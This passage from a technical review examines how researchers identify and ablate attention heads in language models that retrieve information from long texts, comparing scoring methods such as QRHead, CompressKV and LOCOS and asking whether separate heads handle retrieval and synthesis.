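| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Top heads by retrieval score | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Top heads by QRscore, computed on needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Top heads by QRscore, computed on LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The heads in the third and fourth rows were chosen using the same kind of test, so the difference between the rows comes from the score. That difference is 9 points in Qwen but less than 2 in Llama. In Llama, heads chosen for copying find passages nearly as well as heads chosen for finding them, even though the two lists share only 8 of their top 32 heads.

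The QRHead ranking is fairly stable. When the researchers computed it from three separate samples of 128 search questions, any two of the resulting rankings shared at least 50 of their top 64 heads. The heads also transferred to other kinds of text, which is why *DySCO* uses them.

All the LongMemEval questions in the ranking test needed several pieces of evidence, while the 70 questions used to choose the heads needed only one. The heads still found the pieces, which is good evidence that the same heads locate passages for simple and complex questions. We can learn little from the test about what combines the evidence, because the model answered in a second run, where it was given the selected passages and all its heads were working. The researchers didn't test the method on summarising long documents and say it is unclear whether it would help.

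The second method comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CompressKV*. They measure attention while the model produces its answer, as Wu and colleagues did, but no longer require a head's strongest attention to fall on the matching word. If $A$ is the answer span in the needle and $y_t$ is the token that the model generates at step $t$, a head's score is

$$\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\,y_t\in A\,]\sum_{j\in A}a_{tj}$$

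With the needle about the sandwich in Dolores Park, a head might give 0.40 of its attention to the first token of the text, 0.12 to "eat", 0.05 to "a" and 0.20 to "sandwich" while the model produces "sandwich". The retrieval score gives this head no credit, because its strongest attention is on the first token. The new score gives it 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.37, which avoids the many zeros that the retrieval score produces.

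The score finds heads that attend to a copied word and its neighbours. A step counts only if the generated token is in the answer span, so if the model wrote "picnic" instead of "sandwich", no head would score for that word. The score also can't distinguish a head that uses the meaning of "eat" from one that attends less precisely to "sandwich". Lin, Wang and colleagues call the high scorers semantic retrieval heads and say that they capture "deeper semantic dependencies", which the score alone doesn't show.

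As with the summarisation score, the purpose was to save memory. Many heads attend almost entirely to the beginning and end of a text. If attention from all heads determines which tokens stay in the KV cache, these heads can outweigh the others and the model loses what was in the middle. CompressKV uses only the top semantic retrieval heads in each layer to select tokens, and every head in the layer keeps those tokens. With 3% of the cache, it retained over 97% of full performance on a set of question-answering tasks, and with 0.07% it reached 90% of the original accuracy on the needle test. CompressKV also gives more memory to layers where compression does more damage, so these figures don't measure the value of the heads alone.

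### Scoring what a head writes

Both methods give the same score to two heads with identical attention, even if one writes the answer and the other writes something useless. Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), therefore includes the OV circuit, the part of a head that determines what it writes.

At position $i$, a head's output is a sum with one term, $a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$, for each token $j$ it reads. To get a word's logit, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with a fixed vector for that word. If $u_y$ is the fixed vector for the correct answer $y$, then

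$$\phi_j=a_{ij}\,(x_jW_VW_O)\cdot u_y$$

is the amount that the head adds to the logit of the correct answer by reading token $j$. The first factor depends on where the head reads, and the second on what it writes after reading there.

Gema and colleagues give an example in which two heads both read "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki". The third column below follows from their figures.

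| | Attention to "Eiffel Tower" | Write towards "Yuki" per unit of attention | Contribution $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | about 16 | 1.3 |

Head A writes a vector at right angles to the one for "Yuki", so it neither helps nor harms the answer. Ranking the heads by attention would still put it first, because it attends almost four times as strongly as head B. Head B's 1.3 already includes its low attention weight. Ignoring the model's final rescaling step, adding 1.3 to a word's logit multiplies its odds against any other word by $e^{1.3}$, or about 3.7.

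A head might also raise the logit of "Yuki" wherever it looks, for instance because it favours common names. The second step of the method removes such heads by comparing the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $n$ of the $N$ tokens, the contrast is

$$C=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j$$

The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to the average for a stretch as long as the needle. In an illustration with made-up numbers, Gema and colleagues take a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3. Scaling the second figure gives 58.3 × 12/2,988, or 0.23, so the contrast is about 4.5. A head that contributed equally from every token would have a contrast of zero.

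The last step averages the contrast over every correct answer token the model produces in the trials it answers mostly correctly, so a two-token name counts twice. Gema and colleagues do not set negative scores to zero, which matters for one of their controls.

LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. If one head finds the right passage and passes its location to a second head, which writes the answer, LOCOS credits only the second. It also misses heads whose output becomes useful only after an MLP has processed it. It is therefore better suited to finding the heads that write the answer than the heads that locate the passage.

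### What happens when the top heads are disabled

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models: three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 3, and OLMo-3.1-32B. They used the one-step questions from NoLiMa, with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on 800 other trials.

The experiment disables a head by replacing its query with an average one. The head then spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, whatever the text contains, while its OV circuit stays intact. So although LOCOS was designed to take account of what heads write, the experiment removes their ability to attend selectively.

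The results for Qwen3-8B below are ROUGE-L scores. ROUGE-L here compares the response with the correct name, so a response that omits the name scores low.

| Heads disabled | 5 heads | 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top LOCOS heads | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Top heads by retrieval score, from ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Top heads by retrieval score, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

The model scored 0.401 with no heads disabled and between 0.358 and 0.402 with random heads disabled. Fifty heads are about 4% of this model's total. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B, where 50 heads are only about 1% of the total.

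This is strong evidence that LOCOS finds heads that matter for NoLiMa and that the retrieval score misses many of them. But the retrieval score was the only established detector in the comparison, so the result does not show that LOCOS is better than every earlier method. Gema and colleagues did not test QRHeads or semantic retrieval heads. QRHeads would have been a stronger baseline, since disabling them lowers performance on the ordinary needle test more than disabling the top copying heads does.

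A score of exactly zero could mean that the model has stopped working altogether. To check, Gema and colleagues gave the models tasks that don't require a long text: naming the country a city belongs to, answering popular trivia questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy stayed close to normal. Their dissociation score subtracts the relative loss on these tasks from the relative loss on NoLiMa. For example, if NoLiMa fell from 0.40 to 0 and the other tasks from 0.80 to 0.76, the losses would be 100% and 5%, and the dissociation score would be 0.95. In all six models, the maximum score was higher for LOCOS heads than for random heads or either set of copying heads.

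The models can evidently still produce fluent, correct answers without these heads. But the control questions are only about a line long, so they can't show whether the heads are specific to retrieval or matter for any task with a long text, such as describing its style or identifying its subject.

### How much does the write add?

Unlike the retrieval score, LOCOS measures what a head writes and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gema and colleagues built a version that makes the same comparison with attention weights alone.

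In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads from this attention-only ranking lowered the score to 0.148, compared with 0.292 for the retrieval score's ranking and 0.000 for LOCOS. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the retrieval score therefore comes from measuring attention better, without using the write. The write mattered more in Qwen3-32B, where LOCOS lowered the score to 0.077 and the attention-only ranking lowered it to 0.346. LOCOS also lowered the score more in Gemma-3-12B, but the two rankings did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

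In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version worked better than LOCOS. Disabling its top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, while disabling the top 20 LOCOS heads lowered it only to 0.369. Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS was misjudging heads whose output changes as it passes through later layers. They tried correcting for this with the tuned lens, which learns how to translate each layer's vectors into a prediction of the next word. The corrected LOCOS did nearly as well as the attention-only version when they disabled many heads, but worse than the original LOCOS when they disabled few, so they have no full explanation for this model. They conclude that including what a head writes makes the method more reliable across models, which is fair for these six.

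In the Qwen3 models, the top heads are mostly near the end of the network, as one would expect from a score that measures direct effects on the output. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the ten highest-scoring sets of heads that share keys and values are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. In Gemma-3-12B, though, the top ten range from the first layer to the last.

Gema and colleagues also ran activation patching on two models. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's activity from a normal run, and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct name. Most of the top heads by this test were again in late layers, but only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the top ten by LOCOS. Some of the LOCOS heads may have backups, so no single one matters much. Others may contribute to the answer in a way that later layers cancel. The disabling experiments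 show that the top 50 LOCOS heads matter as a group, but a high score is weak evidence that any particular head matters by itself.

### Is the result built into the method?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so disabling them must lower that logit. The resulting damage might not show that they retrieve anything. As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which they describe as contributing strongly to the correct answer, but from outside the needle. If disabling any strong contributor were enough to ruin the model's answers, disabling these heads should have done so too, but it had no more effect than disabling random heads.

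This control is weaker than it seems, because a head can also get a very negative score by reading the needle and pushing the model away from the answer. In a 3,000-token text with a 12-token needle, the contrast divides the contribution from outside the needle by 249. To score −3 purely from outside the needle, a head would have to add 747 to the answer's logit, far more than the 58.3 in the illustration, whereas it could get the same score from the needle by subtracting only 3. The lowest-scoring heads therefore probably mostly suppress the answer, and disabling them would not be expected to make the model worse. Gema and colleagues note in an appendix that suppressing heads get negative scores. A better control would disable the heads with the largest unscaled contribution to the correct answer from outside the needle.

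Two other results are stronger evidence against the objection. The attention-only ranking does not use information about which word a head favours, yet disabling its top heads also does severe damage in several models. Disabling LOCOS heads also does damage on other tests with other answers. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which both require a model to combine facts. Disabling heads that merely favoured the names used in NoLiMa would not have this effect.

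### Separate heads for meaning?

Gema and colleagues disabled the same LOCOS heads on the ordinary needle test, where the model can find the needle by matching words. Performance fell in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. They infer that some of the top heads write the answer in both kinds of task, while others do so only when the question and the needle have no words in common.

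The steeper fall on NoLiMa doesn't establish that the second group exists. NoLiMa is the harder test, and Qwen3-8B scores only 0.401 on it with all its heads working. The same damage to a shared lookup mechanism could easily lower scores more on a test that gives the model fewer clues. The copying heads also seem to play some part in NoLiMa, since disabling 50 of them lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.292, below every score from disabling random heads.

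A direct test would also apply LOCOS to ordinary needles and compare the two LOCOS rankings. Because both would use the same score, any difference would have to come from the task. Gema and colleagues predict from their formulas that LOCOS and the retrieval score should rank heads similarly on ordinary needles, but they report no LOCOS ranking for those needles.

It is also unclear how much the LOCOS heads depend on meaning. Gema and colleagues say that such heads "synthesize answers from the meaning of an attended span". But if the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" already contain the name "Yuki", a head can answer by copying the name from there, much as an ordinary retrieval head would, only from a neighbouring token. The model would use the knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at a different stage, perhaps in an MLP that processes the landmark or in the QK circuit that matches it with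 the question.

The reversed needles could help test this. When the name comes after the landmark, a head that fetches stored names would have to read from the name itself or from a later token. If the same heads scored highly but shifted their attention this way, they would probably be fetching the name rather than working it out from the landmark. Gema and colleagues don't report results for the two orders separately.

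The results on MuSiQue and BABILong come closest to synthesis. Across the six models and two tests, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of twelve cases, while disabling random heads changed it by more than 0.05 in only one. The comparison with the older score, which selects copying heads, is less clear. Disabling LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in six of the twelve cases, including the large drops in Qwen3-8B. On MuSiQue, however, disabling the top copying heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo. On BABILong, disabling LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in every model, while disabling copying heads slightly raised it in three.

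Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue draws on both literal and non-literal retrieval, which would explain why copying heads matter so much there. The results do not show that either set of heads combines facts, since a model that can't find the separate facts will fail both tests.

The scoring method can't settle the question either, because each needle is a single span. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that LOCOS may miss heads that perform "more diffuse contextual integration", since useful information elsewhere in the text counts against a head. In long texts this penalty is small unless the information is widespread. If a second passage adds 2 to the logit of the answer in the 3,000-token example, the head's score falls by only 2/249, or 0.008. A more serious problem is that the head gets no credit for what it contributes from that passage. Treating both passages as the needle doesn't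 help, because a head that reads only one of them can still score highly. A head that carries an intermediate result, such as the name of a city that leads to the final answer, may add nothing to the logit of the answer itself.

NoLiMa could be adapted to test whether heads combine facts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a second needle, which either agrees with world knowledge or contradicts it, and requires the model to cite the needles that support its answer. A contradicting needle is especially useful because the model can't supply that fact from memory. Suppose one needle says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, another says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the question asks who has been to Rome. Researchers could remove each needle in turn and look for heads that write "Yuki" only when both are present. They would still have to rule out heads that only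 fetch the name after other parts of the model have connected the two facts.

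## Does disabling one kind of head damage only one kind of task?

Nobody seems to have shown that one set of heads serves retrieval and another serves synthesis. That would require a double dissociation, in which disabling each set impairs its own task but not the other. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of disabling insight heads only on the citation task, and disabling LOCOS heads also impaired ordinary copying in most models. Several other studies have compared the damage from disabling different sets of heads, but where they found a double dissociation, one of the two tasks was recalling facts from training, which is neither retrieval from a text nor synthesis.

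### One pool of heads for many facts

Companies listed in the US file a long annual report called a 10-K. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used these reports to build eight tasks in which a model must extract a fact. In three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the heads for each task by the query-focused method, which measures attention from the question to the relevant passage. They then disabled the top-ranked heads for one task at a time and tested each model on all eight tasks.

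In every model, the damage spread broadly across the tasks. If each task had its own heads, most of the damage would have fallen on the task used to rank them. Anand and colleagues then tested whether the ablated heads carry the answer by restoring their normal activity. This recovered much or nearly all of the log-probability that the correct answer had lost. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

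Some tasks were also more fragile than others, and they were partly the same ones in each model. The damage to each task in one model explained between 18% and 59% of the variation in another. The damage caused by disabling each task's heads was much less consistent between models, with only 2% to 15% of the variation explained after allowing for the number of heads disabled. Uneven damage may therefore only reflect differences in how fragile the tasks are, which is a good reason to require both halves of a double dissociation.

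All eight tasks require the model to supply a fact, so the results suggest only that heads do not specialise by the kind of fact. They do not show whether combining facts requires other heads.

### Different heads, similar damage

Two sets of heads can look quite separate and still matter for the same tasks. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) wrote the needle in one language and had the model answer in another. A head scores when it attends most strongly to the word in the needle that corresponds to the word the model is writing, such as "sunny" when the model is writing the German "sonnigen". Patel and colleagues call the high scorers retrieval-transition heads.

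In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 transition heads and the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads shared only two heads for English, German and Swahili, and none for Afrikaans. The two top-50 lists shared about half their heads. Most of the leading transition heads were in layers 14 to 23, while 18 of the top 50 retrieval heads were in the last three layers. This resembles the contrast between insight heads in the middle layers and retrieval heads nearer the end.

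Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads of each kind on tasks that use one language throughout. The table gives averages across languages for MMLU-ProX, a set of reasoning questions, and XQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage.

| Heads masked | Qwen2.5-7B: reasoning (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B: extraction (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B: reasoning (accuracy) | Llama-3.1-8B: extraction (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
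| None | 36.6 | 10.3 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| Random | 36.1 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 33.3 |
| Retrieval | 28.8 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 26.4 |
| Retrieval-transition | 17.9 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 24.7 |

Masking either set of heads lowers both scores, and masking the transition heads lowers them more in every column. Llama's German results come closest to a dissociation. There, masking transition heads lowered the reasoning score more (28.5 points against 18.2), while masking retrieval heads lowered the extraction score more (5.0 against 1.7). The other two languages with both scores don't show this pattern. In English, masking transition heads lowered both scores more, and in Chinese, masking retrieval heads did.

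The large losses in reasoning may also have a simpler cause, which is damage to the models' general language ability. With transition heads masked, Qwen's accuracy fell from 40.6 to 7.1 in German but only from 42.6 to 30.6 in English. Patel and colleagues report that the masking made the models' language less coherent. A model that stops producing coherent German halfway through its working could fail even if these heads do no reasoning.

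### Answering from a text and from memory

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the crossed test in *Cognitive Mirrors*. They used GPT-4o to break 570 reasoning questions into 3,402 short steps, each labelled with one of eight functions. Two of these were "retrieval", which meant finding information in the material provided or in earlier steps, and "recall", which meant remembering a fact from training. They trained a classifier to tell from the heads' activity which function a step needed, and ranked the heads by their contribution to its decisions. They then masked the retrieval heads on both retrieval and recall steps, and did the same with the recall heads.

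| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B: retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Qwen3-8B: retrieval | Qwen3-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

These figures are the percentage of answers that stayed similar to the model's answer before masking. Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation, since each set of heads mattered mainly for its own kind of step. Llama shows a dissociation in only one direction. Masking its recall heads largely spared retrieval, but masking its retrieval heads disrupted recall even more than masking the recall heads did. Qwen's dissociation is less clear on COMET, a finer measure of text similarity. Its COMET score on recall was 79.3 with retrieval heads masked, compared with 89.9 with random heads masked.

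Ma and colleagues also tested whether later steps depend on retrieval. When they masked Llama's retrieval heads throughout a chain of steps, accuracy on the later steps of mathematics, inference, logic and decision-making fell to zero. When they masked the syntax heads instead, accuracy stayed between 77% and 100% on the three kinds of step for which they reported a score. Retrieval heads are evidently important for multi-step reasoning. But because the heads were masked at every step, the test can't show whether the later steps use them directly or fail because the earlier answers were wrong.

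*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports a complete double dissociation between recalling facts and solving linguistic puzzles. Disabling the components for recall lowered recall by 15% and puzzle-solving by 2%. Disabling the components for reasoning lowered recall by 3% and puzzle-solving by 14%. Disabling a random set of the same size lowered both by 2%. The components included whole layers and individual neurons as well as heads, so the result doesn't show that the heads alone divide this way. Recall here again meant memory for facts from training.

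### The Atlas of In-Context Learning

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed division of heads by role. It examines which heads a model uses to answer from a passage in the prompt and which it uses to answer from memory. Its method, AttnLRP, starts from the logit of the model's answer and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit among the parts that contributed to it. It therefore includes a head's indirect effects through later layers, which the retrieval score and LOCOS both leave out.

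Kahardipraja and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Mike Tyson was a firefighter in New York. A model that answers "firefighter" must have used the passage, and a model that answers "boxer" without any passage must have used its memory. For each head, they took its average credit for answers from the passage and subtracted its average credit for answers from memory. They call the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads". In Llama-3.1-8B, each group is about a tenth of all heads.

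They ablated each group of heads, with and without a passage. Removing parametric heads harmed answers from memory but had little effect when the model had a passage, and it helped slightly when the passage contradicted the model's memory. Removing in-context heads severely harmed answers from the passage. Removing 20 of them did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by attention, as Wu and colleagues did. But removing in-context heads also noticeably harmed answers from memory, so the double dissociation is clear only for the parametric heads.

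Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some in-context heads read the question, which a model has to do with or without a passage. They traced the credit further back, to the words each head attended to. They called the heads with the most credit from the question's words "task heads", and those with the most credit from the answer's words in the passage "retrieval heads". Credit from the question peaks in the middle layers, and credit from the answer peaks in later ones.

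They also tested these roles by adding activity instead of removing it. They saved the task heads' outputs from a prompt that asked a question, such as what a person's occupation was, and inserted them while Llama processed another person's biography with no question. Llama then answered the question from the first prompt about the second person, with an average recall (the share of the correct answer's words in the response) of 94.8, compared with 18.0 for random heads. Next, they took the parametric heads' outputs from a prompt about one person and inserted them into a question about another. The model gave the first person's details with a recall of 38.8, compared with 6.7 for random heads. For retrieval heads, they hid a poem's title in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The model copied the title with a recall of 93.5, compared with 15.9 for random heads.

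These tests show that the heads can produce the behaviour, but not that each group produces only that behaviour. One could test this by forcing the task heads to attend to the poem's title, or by inserting the retrieval heads' outputs where the question is missing. The difference between reading a question and copying an answer is still useful for interpreting other ablations, because a set of heads that seems to support synthesis may simply contain heads that read the instruction to summarise.

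### Heads that matter for reasoning

A model that reasons at length writes thousands of tokens before its answer and has to keep track of them. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, looked for the heads that need full access to this text. They used the same kind of gates as DuoAttention but trained them on 3,000 mathematics problems instead of passkey recall, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They call the heads whose gates remained high "reasoning-critical".

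To compare reasoning-critical heads with DuoAttention's retrieval heads, researchers compressed the cache of the highest-ranked heads first, leaving them only the first 16 and last 64 tokens. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B trained for reasoning, compressing the reasoning-critical heads lowered performance much more than compressing the retrieval heads or random heads. In Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, the reasoning-critical and retrieval heads were about equally sensitive to compression.

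The errors also differed. On problems that the model solved with a full cache, compressing retrieval heads mostly led to answers that ran past the length limit, while compressing reasoning-critical heads mostly led to repetition and wrong answers. This suggests that the two sets contribute differently. But the link between retrieval heads and overlong answers is doubtful, because Du and colleagues found that DuoAttention often produced overlong answers too, even though it keeps a full cache for its retrieval heads.

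None of their benchmarks tests retrieval alone, so the comparison can't show whether compressing reasoning-critical heads would harm retrieval. Their results on LongReason, which poses reasoning questions about texts of about 64,000 tokens, suggest that it would. With 60% of heads compressed, the Llama model scored 45.3 when the reasoning-critical heads kept a full cache and 35.3 when DuoAttention's retrieval heads did, compared with 49.3 when nothing was compressed. The compressed heads could read hardly any of the text, so the reasoning-critical set must include heads that are good at finding information in it. The sets are also coarse, because each gate controls a group of four or seven heads that share keys and values.

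*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares "composition-oriented" and "preservation-oriented" heads, labels that sound closer to synthesis. Removing the composition-oriented heads first lowers reasoning accuracy faster than removing the preservation-oriented heads or random heads first. This is again half of a double dissociation, which would also need a task on which removing the preservation-oriented heads does more damage.

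### Counting records in a long text

In the study closest to synthesis, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked models to count them. No single record contains the answer, so the model has to combine information from all of them. When models answered immediately in texts of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Writing out their reasoning first raised models' accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over all the lengths and counts tested.

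They studied two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in detail. When these models answer at once, some heads attend to many records together just before the model gives the number. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval. If $M_h$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the $N$ records, and $p_j$ is the share of that total on record $j$, its score is

$$B_h=\frac{M_h\,e^{H_h}}{N},\qquad H_h=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\ln p_j$$

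The term $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records that the head attends to. Suppose there are four records. A head that gives each one 0.15 of its attention has a total of 0.6 and an effective number of 4, so it scores 0.6. A head that gives all 0.6 to one record has an effective number of 1, so it scores 0.15. The retrieval score ranks these two heads in the opposite order because it counts only the highest weight.

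When Shan and colleagues disabled the top broad-retrieval heads at the point of the answer, Qwen's count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true number, and Gemma's by 24.7%. Disabling random heads from the same layers changed the counts by only 4.0% and 6.0%, so damage at that depth alone doesn't explain the effect. This is good evidence that some heads gather information from several passages at once.

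However, the heads may not do the adding. While the model reads the text, its vectors at each record already contain a rough running total, so later heads could be collecting partial counts. A simple classifier identified the right number from these totals only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. Shan and colleagues could not reliably raise or lower the final answer by shifting the running total at the last record. It is still unclear how the model combines the records when it answers immediately.

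When the model reasons in writing, it lists the records one by one. Just before each new item, certain heads concentrate their attention on the next record in the text, which Shan and colleagues call targeted retrieval. Each head's score is the share of its attention on that record. Disabling the highest-scoring heads raised the rate of failure to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points for random heads from the same layers. Failures on the final count rose by 100 points in both models, but disabling random heads also raised them by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma. In Qwen, the experiment disabled 128 heads, about 11% of the total.

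Written reasoning turns counting into a series of lookups, and the list records what the model has found. To show that the final number comes from the list, Shan and colleagues erased the model's internal representations of the original records after it had finished listing them. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Erasing the representations of the list lowered accuracy to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma.

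They also looked for what determines where the model reads next. They copied the model's internal state at one list item, such as the sixth, over its state at the item before. In 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, the model then skipped ahead to the seventh record. The copied state includes the record's content as well as the count, so the model could be continuing from a particular record instead of from a number.

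A task made of many lookups also exaggerates any damage to retrieval. If each lookup succeeds 99% of the time, the model finds all of ten records about 90% of the time. If an ablation lowers each lookup's success rate to 90%, the chance of finding all ten drops to about 35%. Heads that only fetch single records could therefore look like aggregation heads. This may partly explain why masking retrieval heads did so much harm to chain-of-thought reasoning in Wu and colleagues' tests.

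In their main experiments, Shan and colleagues disabled the broad-retrieval heads only during immediate answers and the targeted-retrieval heads only during written reasoning. Both models can work in either mode with the same weights, so it would be straightforward to also disable each kind of head in the other mode. That would show whether reading many passages at once and reading them one by one depend on different heads.

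The table compares the ablations that involve different sets of heads or components.

| Study | What they disabled | Did each set mainly damage its own task? |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Heads for eight kinds of fact | No, the damage spread across tasks |
| Patel and colleagues | Retrieval and retrieval-transition heads | No, each set damaged reasoning and extraction |
| Ma and colleagues | Retrieval and recall heads | Yes in Qwen3-8B, one half only in Llama-3.1-8B |
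| *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* | Layers, heads and neurons for recall and for reasoning | Yes |
| Kahardipraja and colleagues | In-context and parametric heads | One half only |
| Du and colleagues | Reasoning-critical and retrieval heads | No separate retrieval task |
| Shan and colleagues | Broad-retrieval and targeted-retrieval heads | No crossed test in the main experiments |

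### What happens to written summaries?

None of these experiments tests summarisation, but *DeCoRe* (2024), which presents a method for reducing made-up statements, does. The researchers masked retrieval heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had it summarise single news articles from XSum. They scored the summaries by ROUGE-L and by factKB, a measure of factual consistency. The ± figures show how much the results varied between sets of randomly chosen heads.

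| Heads masked | ROUGE-L: retrieval heads | ROUGE-L: random heads | factKB: retrieval heads | factKB: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 36.6 | 44.5 ± 4.9 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 ± 14.7 |
| 100 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 28.5 ± 9.3 |

Masking 100 retrieval heads left the summaries' overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, almost unchanged but cut their factual score by nearly two-thirds. A researcher who looked only at ROUGE-L would conclude that summarising doesn't need retrieval heads. The studies of memory-saving methods relied on overlap scores like this one, so they may have missed similar errors.

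It is less certain that the factual errors come from losing retrieval heads in particular, because masking random heads also lowered factKB scores, by widely varying amounts. The difference between retrieval heads and random heads is much clearer in question answering. On questions whose passages contradict what the model learned in training, masking ten retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 42.9%, whereas masking ten random heads raised it slightly, to 61.4%.

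*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) reports a clearer result for long answers based on a source text. The more retrieval heads the researchers masked, the less faithful the answers were to the source, while masking random other heads had no significant effect. Incomplete answers were the most common error, followed by made-up content, a pattern similar to the model's ordinary mistakes. No study seems to have tested how masking retrieval heads affects summaries that combine several documents.

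There is some indirect evidence on summarising from training. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, the researchers had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained it to prefer the normal answers. As controls, they took the worse answers from the same model with an equal number of other heads masked, or from a smaller model. These are the scores on texts of 128,000 tokens:

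| Source of the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B: citation | Llama-3.1-8B: re-ranking | Llama-3.1-8B: summaries | Qwen3-8B: citation | Qwen3-8B: re-ranking | Qwen3-8B: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.1 | 13.7 | 27.8 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 43.1 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 5.3 | 18.2 | 33.5 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 42.3 |
| Other heads masked | 3.5 | 11.4 | 34.6 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 42.3 |
| Smaller model | 4.2 | 13.4 | 33.1 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 44.3 |

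In Llama, only the training with retrieval heads masked clearly improved re-ranking (putting passages in order of relevance), and it improved citation the most. Summaries improved by five to seven points with all three sources in the table, and the most when the researchers masked other heads. They improved by only 2.7 points in another control, where both answers came from the normal model and a different model judged which was worse. The pattern was broadly the same when the researchers took the user requests from a different collection. Llama's better summaries therefore don't seem to come from masking retrieval heads in particular. In Qwen, citation again improved most with retrieval heads masked. Its summaries improved only with the smaller model's answers, by 1.3 points, and got slightly worse with either kind of head masked.

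This fits the idea that citing depends more on retrieval heads than summarising does. But the researchers trained each model only once per condition. The training could also change any of the model's weights, so this evidence is much less direct than an ablation. The summary score could also have stayed level because it is not sensitive enough to better retrieval. Masking the retrieval heads in the models before this training and scoring the same three tasks would be a more direct test, provided the summary score included a check of the facts.

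## Can a single attention head be given a single role?

Many heads behave consistently enough for a label to be useful, but a label based on one test usually describes only part of what the head does. A head's importance to the model also depends on which other heads are working. Both points matter for synthesis, because a model might combine passages without any head that specialises in doing so.

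### The case for fixed roles

The strongest argument for fixed roles is that the scores are stable. Rankings of summarisation heads and query-focused heads stay similar across samples of text, and retrieval scores mostly persist after further training. Disabling the top heads also usually does much more damage than disabling random ones. However, further training can produce new specialised heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes heads that emerge when developers train a finished model to reason.

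Li and Subramani measured this consistency example by example. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks that mattered most, using two separate methods. In the median case, 89% of the components selected for an example by the first method, and 78% by the second, were also selected for at least half of the other examples. But the two methods mostly selected different components. Their sets for the same task overlapped by 23%, less than the 56% overlap between the first method's sets for two different tasks.

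A stable score shows that a head keeps doing what the score measures. It doesn't show that the head does nothing else.

### Assigning roles by effect

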